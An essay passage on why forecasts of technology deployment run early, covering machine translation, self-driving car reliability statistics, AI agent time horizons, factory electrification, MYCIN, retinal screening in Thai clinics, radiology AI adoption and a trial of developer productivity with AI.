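Observers in the 1950s could have distinguished a promising first step from a staged one without hindsight. When a group at Georgetown claimed fully automatic, high-quality translation of chemical texts, Bar-Hillel proposed two tests. Either an outside body should choose a large and varied set of texts and compare the output with a qualified translator's, or the group should publish its whole program so that others could look for failures. Neither had happened. The group had shown mostly texts prepared in advance, and its output on a less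 fully prepared one was far from high quality. Hutchins reports that in 1961 researchers who had left Georgetown showed excellent translations from *Pravda* at a conference in England and turned down every request to try other texts.

Another test is to enlarge the system, which often takes little work. If the Georgetown team had doubled the vocabulary in 1954 with words that someone else had picked, they could have counted how many new entries worked with the six rules and how many needed special treatment. The Wright brothers could fly further with improved versions of the same design, while the Georgetown team dropped its coding as soon as it tried to build on it. Working through the perceptron with pencil and paper would have revealed the problem with the two lights.

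A trend needs several measurements, which Simon did not have in 1957, so his forecast was a guess. By the early 1980s, chess programs were gaining strength fairly steadily with each further move they searched ahead, and a forecaster who knew how quickly computers were speeding up could use that to estimate a reasonable date for the same goal.

A field may still succeed by other means when one of its systems fails these tests, as translation did, so a failure justifies withholding a date but not saying "never". Victor Yngve, who had taken over Bar-Hillel's work at MIT, took this position when ALPAC asked him about fully automatic translation. He was convinced that it would some day be feasible and economical, but said that the basic knowledge was missing and that it was "anybody's guess" how soon researchers could obtain it.

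## From working most of the time to working reliably: self-driving cars

Machine translation required a different method. Self-driving cars took just as long, even though the early demonstrations used roughly the right approach and better methods helped later. A van drove itself along a German motorway in 1987, but the American public could not take a driverless taxi on a motorway until November 2025. For many of the years in between, cars could handle almost everything on an ordinary trip. A hundred-mile demonstration shows very little about the rest, because an event that happens once in a million miles will almost never happen during it.

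### How much a faultless run proves

Suppose that a car has the same small probability r of failing in every mile, whatever happened in the miles before. The chance that it drives n miles without a failure is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

A long faultless run counts against a high failure rate because a car that bad would probably have failed by then. To rule out a rate r with confidence C, the run must be so long that a car with that rate would get through it with a probability of only 1 − C. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 1 − C and solving for n gives

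n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

To show with 95% confidence that a car fails less often than a given rate, it must drive without a failure for about three times the average distance between failures at that rate, because −ln(0.05) is about 3. A faultless drive of 1,000 miles therefore shows only that the car probably fails less than once in 330 miles. Human drivers on American roads have about one reported crash every 526,000 miles.

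Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report that the research organisation RAND published in 2016, applied this formula to deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the distance needed to show at 95% confidence that a car is no worse is

n = 3.00 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Google, which had the best-known fleet at the time, drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

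The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies during the trial. With one death, the same formula extended to allow for it gives about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for stricter tests and for less serious outcomes, using human rates of 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles:

| What the trial has to show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
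|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The car's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

They concluded that companies can't establish safety by test driving alone and will also need simulations, staged tests and pilot services. Even then, some uncertainty will remain when the public starts using the cars.

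In a mailing-list exchange that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, the software safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini points out that the calculation assumes the system and the way people use it stay the same. Developers keep changing the software, so miles driven with an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The calculation also treats distance as the only evidence, while an engineer may have other good reasons to think that a certain failure can't happen.

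Long tasks have a related problem. If a system does each step correctly 99% of the time, and one mistake ruins the whole task, the chance that it completes 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

To complete 99% of 100-step tasks, a system that gets 99% of steps right would have to get 99.99% right, making a hundredth as many mistakes. Someone watching a 20-step demonstration could hardly tell the two systems apart, since the worse one would finish without a mistake 82% of the time. Noticing mistakes helps a great deal, because if the 99% system caught and repaired nine in ten of its own errors, it would complete about 90% of the 100-step tasks.

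### From an empty motorway to public roads

Ernst Dickmanns, an engineer at the German armed forces' university in Munich, fitted a Mercedes van with cameras and computers. In 1987 it drove itself for more than 20 km at up to 96 km/h, on a stretch of motorway that had not yet opened to traffic. By 1995 his group had a car that travelled more than 1,600 km between Munich and Denmark in ordinary traffic and drove about 95% of the distance itself. But a person took over every 9 km on average, which would mean several times on many commutes.

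In 2007 DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a race through the streets of a disused air force base in California. The course was about 60 miles long and had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, but the cars had to obey traffic rules among other robots and human drivers. Six of the 11 finalists completed it, and two of those six had a slow collision with each other. One collision in roughly 360 miles of driving by the successful cars was a great achievement for 2007, but it was about 1,500 times the rate of reported crashes on American roads.

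Google hired engineers from the leading teams and began its own project in 2009. Its first goal was to drive ten 100-mile routes in California without a person taking over. The team managed this in 2010, but it could retry a route after a failure, so the ten successes are even weaker evidence of reliability than a single faultless drive of 1,000 miles.

Google then collected much better data. California requires companies to report how often a test driver takes over because the technology has failed or for safety. Google reported one such event per 1,244 miles in its first report, which covered the period up to November 2015, and one per 5,128 miles in 2016, a fourfold improvement. The next improvement, of about 2.6 times, took three years, bringing the distance to 13,219 miles in 2019. These figures are only a rough guide to reliability, because companies have some choice over which events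 to count and where to test. But they suggest how people with good data could still choose dates that were too early, by extrapolating from the rapid improvement at the start.

A car that drives well most of the time can also create a new hazard, because the person supervising it may stop paying attention. Google lent employees a motorway version that needed constant supervision, and found that they soon stopped watching. Some used their phones or fell asleep. The company abandoned this product and decided to build a car that needed no supervision. Its engineers then had to make the car handle every rare event that an attentive person might have handled.

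### Brin, Urmson and Musk

In September 2012 Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years. In March 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said that his 11-year-old son would be old enough for a driving licence in four and a half years, and that the team was committed to making sure he didn't need one. This was a goal at least as much as a forecast. In December 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, predicted complete autonomy in about two years. In April 2019 he said there would be more than a million Tesla robotaxis the following year.

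In 2017, Google's project, by then called Waymo, put cars with nobody in the driver's seat on public roads in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. It started charging for rides in late 2018, but most cars still had an employee at the wheel. In October 2020, it opened a driverless service to the general public.

| Forecast | Deadline | The technology | The scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brin, 2012: ordinary people can experience it | 2017 | Tests without a driver began in 2017 | Selected families got supervised rides in 2017; anyone could ride without a driver in part of Phoenix from 2020 |
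| Urmson, 2015: his son won't need a licence | Late 2019 | Some passengers near Phoenix were riding without a driver | Service reached Google's home city in 2025 |
| Musk, 2019: over a million Tesla robotaxis | 2020 | Tesla's cars still needed an attentive driver | Tesla began in one city in 2025, with an employee on board |

Brin was right if a ride with a supervisor counts. If he meant a driverless service open to everyone, the wait was about eight years instead of five, a ratio of 1.6. Urmson was roughly right about the technology but wrong about its scale, because a taxi service in Arizona doesn't let a teenager in California do without a licence. Measured by when Waymo's service reached Mountain View in June 2025, his ratio was about 2.3. Musk was wrong about the technology, so no amount of spending on manufacturing would have let him meet his date.

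Urmson became more careful about scale soon afterwards. In March 2016 he said that self-driving cars might take three years to reach people in some places and thirty in others. Unlike a single date, this estimate separated the first deployment from the last. Three years turned out to be nearly right for Phoenix.

### What held the cars up

Arizona had welcomed self-driving cars since 2015 and imposed few rules, and Phoenix has wide streets and almost no snow. Even so, Waymo took three years, with a pause of some months during the pandemic, to get from its first tests there with an empty driver's seat to a service open to everyone. Regulation explains little of that delay. Most of it probably came from the difficulty of becoming confident that the cars could handle events they had seldom encountered.

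Rare events delay deployment even after engineers know about them. Suppose a certain kind of roadworks causes a driving error once in a million miles. By the formula above, engineers would have to drive three million miles on ordinary roads without a recurrence to show with 95% confidence that a repair had made the error any rarer. That would have taken about 15 years at Google's average pace from 2009 to 2015, whereas Waymo's driverless cars averaged about that distance every week between January 2025 and June 2026. Engineers can shorten the test by simulating the roadworks or building them on a private track, but they have to know what to recreate. A company therefore needs to know about rare failures before it can safely run a large service, even though running one is the fastest way to learn about them.

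Regulation mattered more in California. The state did not authorise Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour until August 2023, almost three years after the service opened in Phoenix. San Francisco's streets are also harder to drive on, which explains part of the delay.

Cost and mapping mainly affected how far the service could spread once it worked. Waymo prepares a detailed map of each area and needs places to charge, clean and repair its cars. Each fifth-generation car carried five lidars (sensors that measure distance with laser light), six radars and 29 cameras, according to IBTimes UK's *Waymo Driverless Taxis Now on Freeways* (2025). Five years after the opening in Phoenix, Waymo served only five metropolitan areas. But new places also bring new rare events, so we can't attribute all of the slow expansion to money. Waymo notes that the cities in its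 safety data have no appreciable snowfall, so those data provide no evidence about driving in snow.

Accidents stopped other companies. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber sold its self-driving division less than three years later. In October 2023 a car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Each case began with a situation that the car had rarely or never encountered and handled badly, although a history of the industry could list both under regulation, accidents or money.

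For Google and Waymo, reliability roughly accounts for most of the ten years between the 1,000-mile test in 2010 and the public service in 2020, while cost, mapping and permission account for most of the slowness of the expansion over the next five. Forecasters who ignored the second period misjudged the scale of deployment, and those who also expected the first to be shorter misjudged the technology as well.

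### The service in late 2026

Waymo grew fast once its cars were reliable enough for it to sell rides in several cities. It gave 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 and 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. By 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week. eWeek thought that, if the earlier growth continued, Waymo could reach a million a week by early 2026, which was too optimistic. Even after a technology works, its growth in two or three cities is a poor guide to how fast it will spread.

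Waymo (2023) reported two collisions serious enough for a police report in its first million miles without a driver. Human drivers would have almost exactly that many at Kalra and Paddock's national rate, but two collisions are far too few to establish whether the cars were better or worse. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million driverless miles, and the evidence was much stronger. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death (about 3 instead of an expected 58) than people driving the same distance in the same areas.

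The company made these comparisons itself, but it counts crashes from reports it must file by law, and it publishes its data and methods. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which analysed about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police. In Austin, however, Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes, but they cover a longer period and leave out minor collisions, so both results can be correct.

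The total of 271.3 million miles is close to the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated, but it doesn't pass their test. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo did nothing wrong, but the human death rate also includes deaths regardless of fault. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect. When two cars crash, the national rate divides the deaths by the miles of both, while the rate for one company's fleet divides the same deaths by only that fleet's miles. At the national rate we would expect about three deaths in 271 million miles, so we can't yet conclude much from deaths alone. The difference in serious injuries is large enough to be convincing for city streets.

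Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes motorways, where its record is shorter and worse. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that the company had been aiming for motorways since 2009 and first offered the public driverless rides on them in November 2025. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called motorway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master". Dickmanns had begun on motorways because the lanes are clear and nobody crosses the road. But collisions at high speed do more harm, and police operations and roadworks differ from those on city streets. Three months before the launch, Musk had said that Waymos couldn't drive on motorways because their different types of sensor might disagree, but the problems that followed the launch had other causes.

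Waymo voluntarily stopped its motorway rides in May 2026, partly because its cars had tried to drive through construction sites. It recalled 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to the motorways in July (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed construction zone south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended motorway rides everywhere, and the ban will last until the company shows the department that it has corrected the problem (Kelety, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026).

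Nobody was hurt in the construction zones and the cars hit nothing, so these failures wouldn't appear in a table of crashes. A fleet can have an excellent average safety record and still make the same dangerous mistake whenever it meets a certain situation. The summer repair evidently didn't work, or covered too few of the situations.

The ban is a regulatory delay, but the cars' unreliability in roadworks led to it. It mostly limits the scale of Waymo's business. Waymo had offered motorway rides in five of its 13 operating areas, and it can still use city streets in all of them. WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026) cites Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who thinks the loss of convenient airport trips is a serious problem because they make up much of the value the company could gain.

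### AI agents at 50%, 80% and beyond

AI agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks, such as finding and repairing a fault in software. The research organisation METR has measured how their reliability falls as tasks get longer. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed with a given probability. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs an agent on more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time.

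For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, the horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. If both horizons keep doubling at the same pace, we can calculate how long it will take the 80% horizon to reach the present 50% horizon:

lag = log₂(50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon) × doubling time

The two horizons differ by a factor of about 5.5, or 2.5 doublings. METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 from its original data, and about 4.3 months since 2023 in its newer estimate.

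METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026 and warned then that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Naam gives the model an 80% horizon of four hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The second row below uses the 16-hour limit as the model's 50% horizon, so the lag is only a rough estimate.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Doublings | Lag if horizons double every 4.3 months | Lag if every 7 months |
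|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 25 minutes | 2.5 | 11 months | 17 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 16 hours or so | 4 hours | 2 | 9 months | 14 months |

Someone who sees an agent complete a day's work half the time could therefore expect agents to manage such work four times out of five about a year later. It is tempting to continue the calculation to 99%. METR's curve has the form

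chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. GPT-5's two horizons imply that b is about 0.8. Its 99% horizon would then be about 30 seconds, and the lag from 50% to 99% would be about eight doublings, or three years at the faster pace. Getting from 99% to 99.9% would take another year and a half.

These last figures depend almost entirely on the shape of the curve. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Establishing a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence takes about 300 successes in a row, by the formula for faultless trials. Fithian's reanalysis of METR's results, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), had only 228 tasks of all lengths. METR expects horizons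 at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but the evidence comes from agents that fail between a fifth and half of the time.

Counting doublings also assumes that each one is equally difficult. Fithian found that tasks taking a person 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily above half an hour. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A calculation that lowers GPT-5's horizon from two hours to 30 seconds covers the entire range from 30 minutes to 2 minutes, where difficulty changes little.

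Some other errors in the horizons have less effect on the lag. An error that multiplies the 50% and 80% horizons by the same factor cancels out. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Correcting only one of the horizons can still change the lag. METR (2026) reports that fixing a modelling mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and a 20% cut would shorten the lag by more than a month if the 80% horizons stayed the same.

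An agent's failures, like Waymo's, are unevenly spread. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying would help only with the mixed group. Although the average success rate was 50%, an employer whose work resembles the first group could use the agent at once, while one whose work resembles the second would have to wait for a better model.

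METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides figures for real research tasks inside the company. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated unaided success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%. On tasks of four to eight hours, it was 35% in October. Success therefore changes quite slowly with task length, and extending the same slope gives 80% success on tasks of roughly a quarter of an hour.

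Naam estimates about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and nine minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and a general index of AI ability were 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap was predictable, because METR measures human time with people who are new to a project, and experts who know it can be much faster. But Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the chart implied. If so, the lag for real work is longer than the table above suggests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities most relevant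 to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

Agents can nevertheless be useful at a level of reliability that would be disastrous in a car, because a person can check their work and redo whatever is wrong. A passenger can't check a car's decision at a junction and have it try again. Suppose that checking an agent's work takes a fifth of the time of doing it. At 50% success, the person spends 20% of the original time checking and an average of 50% redoing, which saves 30%. At 80% success, the saving is 60%. Agents can therefore enter everyday use under supervision years before anyone should leave them unsupervised with tasks like making payments or changing a hospital's records. But the saving lasts only while people keep checking, and Google's employees stopped watching the road once the car was driving well.

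## Work that falls to users, organisations and regulators

A new tool creates a lot of work for people who didn't build it, such as checking what an AI agent has done. Customers have to fit the tool into their existing work, train their staff, settle who is liable when it fails and find a way to pay for it. Regulators may have to approve it. Sometimes an organisation has to redesign its work before the tool is worth having, which the builders can't do on its behalf.

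### Electric motors in steam-age factories

Light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making businesses more efficient. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) uses this delay to explain why computers had by then done little for productivity.

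A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, and belts carried the motion to the machines. Owners stacked the floors around the engine and placed machines where the shafts could reach them, even if materials then had to travel back and forth. The shafts had to keep turning even when only one machine was in use.

Many factory owners began by using an electric motor to turn the existing shafts, and changed little else. They gained much more when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of the work, build on a single floor and stop one machine without stopping the rest. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) argues that electricity saved energy, but that the extra output from the same labour and capital mattered more. Owners had to redesign their factories to get that extra output.

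In 1899 electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical drive in American factories, and took about two more decades to reach half. By 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one, their share was 78%. Productivity growth in American manufacturing rose sharply after the First World War, and David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute this to the new kind of factory.

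In a passage that Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes, David says the main cause of the delay was that replacing a serviceable steam plant didn't pay. Suppose that a steam plant costs $10,000 a year to run. An electric plant would cost $7,000 to run, plus $5,000 a year to pay for the building and motors. The owner has already paid for the steam plant, so the choice is between

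keeping steam = $10,000 a year

switching = $7,000 + $5,000 = $12,000 a year

Suppose a factory owner has already paid for a steam plant that costs $10,000 a year to run. An electric plant would cost $7,000 a year to run plus $5,000 a year for the plant itself, so switching would lose the owner $2,000 a year. A new company would have to spend $5,000 a year on either kind of plant, so it would compare $15,000 for steam with $12,000 for electricity and choose electricity. If every new plant is electric and owners replace each plant after 40 years, half of an evenly aged stock of factories will still run on steam 20 years later. An engineer who correctly showed in 1885 that electric drive was better would also have needed to know how old the country's factories were to forecast how quickly it would spread.

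Motors also improved and electricity became cheaper during the same decades, so this is only part of the explanation. The comparison with software is also loose, because a company can try a program without putting up a building. But companies can make the same mistake as the first factory owners by adding a new tool to an old process and expecting the gains that come from changing the process.

### MYCIN

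Medicine has some of the clearest cases of software that passed its tests long before hospitals could use it. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on antibiotics for serious infections, using rules that specialists helped write. In two early tests, judges approved of about 75% of its advice. Its makers thought this was low for an expert program, but the judges knew they were assessing a computer, and nobody had measured how often specialists approve of one another's advice.

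*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) avoided both problems. A doctor who did not know the program's methods picked ten difficult cases of meningitis. MYCIN, five specialists on Stanford's faculty and three people junior to them each prescribed a treatment for every case from the same written summaries, and the researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them.

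| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Average of the five faculty specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 0.4 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Junior doctor (resident) | 36 (45%) | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

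MYCIN beat the highest-rated specialist by two ratings out of 80, on only ten cases, which suggests it was about as good as the specialists. Someone had also already found the relevant facts and written them down, help that MYCIN would not have had on a ward.

Hospitals never put MYCIN into routine use. A National Academies text called it a classic "although not actively used". Yu and colleagues had written that nobody yet knew whether doctors would accept the program, what it would cost or what its legal implications were.

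*The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter from the MYCIN project, lists nine steps from the first design of an expert system to its general release. The blinded trial was step 4. Step 5 was a formal test of whether the intended users would accept the system, and essentially no expert system had been through one. The remaining steps were a long trial in a working environment, large-scale studies of usefulness, changes for wide distribution, and release with a plan for maintenance. Many doctors did not want to learn to use a keyboard, and the chapter warns that doctors may reject a system that takes too much of their time, even if it excels at everything else.

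MYCIN's makers therefore did consider users. They based their list of steps on one that two of them had published in 1975, four years before the trial results appeared. But the list contains no durations, and a university research group could not complete most of the later steps by itself.

### An eye test in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, and it can eventually lead to blindness. Google developed a system to detect it in photographs of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested the system on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme. The system found 97% of the cases that needed a referral, compared with 74% for human graders, and raised slightly more false alarms. All of these images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to assess.

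For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses in eleven Thai clinics. Before the system arrived, a nurse photographed the patient's eyes, made a first assessment and sent the images to an eye specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to answer. Most nurses felt able to tell whether the disease was present, but not how severe it was. A reliable answer within minutes would have been a great improvement.

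Only two of the eleven clinics had a screening room that nurses could darken. Pupils stay small in a bright room, which makes the images worse. In the first six months the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. A rejection came with an instruction to refer the patient to a specialist, who might be a long journey away, even if the nurse could see nothing wrong in the image. For this reason, some nurses discouraged patients from taking part. The clinics also had to send each image over the internet, which took 60 to 90 seconds on a slow connection. When the connection failed at one clinic, staff screened 100 patients that day instead of 200.

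The system's accuracy was not the main problem. A later study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, found the system 94.7% accurate at detecting sight-threatening disease among 7,651 patients in working clinics, where specialists checked every image. Staff referred 31.5% of these patients, for reasons including disease, unusable images and poor eyesight. The laboratory test had been a good guide to how well the system would read clear photographs, but it could not show how often nurses could take them.

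Google employees did much of the fieldwork, so insiders can discover these obstacles by visiting the people who will use the product. Google acknowledged in its account of the study, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, that getting from initial research to a useful product can take years.

### Hinton's advice about radiologists

At a conference in Toronto in 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought AI would obviously outperform them within five years, though according to Inside Story he added that it might take ten. The economist Gans, who was there, recalls that nobody on stage objected, and argues that we should separate Hinton's prediction from his advice.

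Hinton's prediction was fairly accurate. Mousa reports in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that by 2017 a model could detect pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. Hinton was right that doctors would have software that matches or exceeds their performance, according to Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs* (2026). But most of the products Mousa describes look for a single condition in one type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at hospitals that did not supply the original data.

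The advice turned out badly. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in the ten years after Hinton spoke. Their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 jobs, 1,470 of which had been open for more than 60 days. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites an official projection that radiology jobs will grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations.

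Training a radiologist takes five or six years after medical school. If American hospitals had stopped training them in 2016, they would now be missing about five years' worth of new radiologists, or roughly 5,000 people, on top of the existing shortage. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been talking only about image analysis. That makes his prediction look better but leaves his advice to stop training radiologists without support, because that decision depends on the whole job.

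Researchers who followed radiologists in three hospitals in 2012 found that the radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went to supervising scans, teaching and talking to other doctors and patients. The many radiologists who now work remotely spend a larger share of their time on interpretation. Radiologists' caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because AI had made scans faster and cheaper to produce.

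Employment of radiologists has risen even though many of them use AI. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk -- it moves it to patients* reports that about half of radiologists in the United States use it in some form. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

AI tools for radiology don't always save time. In Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026), the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz explains that software for detecting abnormalities can slow radiologists down because they have to check every finding. RT Medical's *What radiologists expected from AI, and what they report* (2026) describes a survey of 215 breast radiologists. The half who used an approved AI tool for detecting cancer reported much smaller gains than they had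 expected before installing it. In another 2026 survey, more than a quarter of the doctors had received no training in AI.

### Approval, liability and payment

American rules make it much easier to sell software that assists a radiologist than software that replaces one. Mousa explains that the maker of an assistive tool only has to show the FDA that it performs as well as products already on the market. The maker of a tool that works alone must also show that it will reject any image it can't handle, such as a blurred one. This protects patients, but it can also leave many images unread where poor ones are common, as in the Thai clinics. Retraining an approved model requires a new approval, so products in hospitals tend to lag behind the best models.

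Hospitals also need to know who will pay if the software misses a tumour. Many malpractice policies now cover only readings that a licensed doctor has reviewed. One company that sells an autonomous eye test compensates clinics for the test's errors, as long as they followed the label instructions.

Even when a tool is approved and insured, someone has to pay for its use. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurance programmes in the United States, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading. In 2023 the country had more than 500 approved medical AI devices but only 16 AI procedures that a hospital could bill for, according to *Artificial intelligence for cardiac imaging is ready for widespread clinical use*. Some billing codes only record that a doctor used AI, and *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* notes that these don't guarantee payment.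 A market-data firm's report, summarised in Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), concludes that payment determines which imaging tools come into wide use.

Mammography shows how strong this effect is. The FDA approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and from 2001 Medicare paid radiologists $7 extra for each screening mammogram they read with it. By 2010 they were using it for about 74% of American mammograms. Yet a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that the seven clinics that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and found no more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018. The software had looked useful in trials, but a forecaster could have predicted its spread better from the $7 payment than from the trial results.

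Professional standards and patients' attitudes can add to the delay. The American College of Radiology approved its first practice standard for imaging AI in May 2026 (The Cancer Letter, *American College of Radiology approves first ever Practice Parameter*, 2026). In RBMA's *New Survey* (2026), 84% of 1,007 Americans aged 65 and over wanted only a doctor to review their scans, and 6% were comfortable with AI doing it without full supervision. RBMA represents radiology businesses, which have an interest in that answer, but the gap is very wide.

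### Sixteen programmers

Programmers face few of these barriers. They can install a new tool in minutes, no regulator has to license it, and they understand computers better than most users do. They can still misjudge how well a tool fits their work.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a trial for METR with 16 experienced developers. Each worked on a large open-source project that they already knew, on average for five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took two hours on average, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A random draw then decided whether they could use AI for that task. The researchers measured

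change in time = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

| Source of the estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers expected a task that would take two hours without AI to take about 91 minutes with it, but the measured effect implies about 143 minutes. The confidence interval was wide, from 2% to 39% slower, but every group, on average, had predicted that AI would speed up the work.

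These forecasts were about how much AI would help the developers, not how long it would take to reach them, since most already used it. The results therefore can't be turned into a lead time. They are still relevant to why people predict deployment too early, because someone who overestimates how much a tool helps will probably also expect other people to want it sooner than they do.

The developers' forecasts were off by 43 percentage points, and those of the machine-learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were off by 57. Knowing the work seems to have helped more than knowing the technology, although one result from one trial is weak evidence. The experts knew the design of the trial and could earn up to $50 for an accurate forecast, so carelessness is unlikely to explain their error. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had saved them time, which resembles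 the faulty memories that Roy and Christenfeld studied. People who misremember a tool's effect can use it for months without correcting their forecasts.

The result applies to the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a second study with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR (2026) estimates that these ten took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and that the new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

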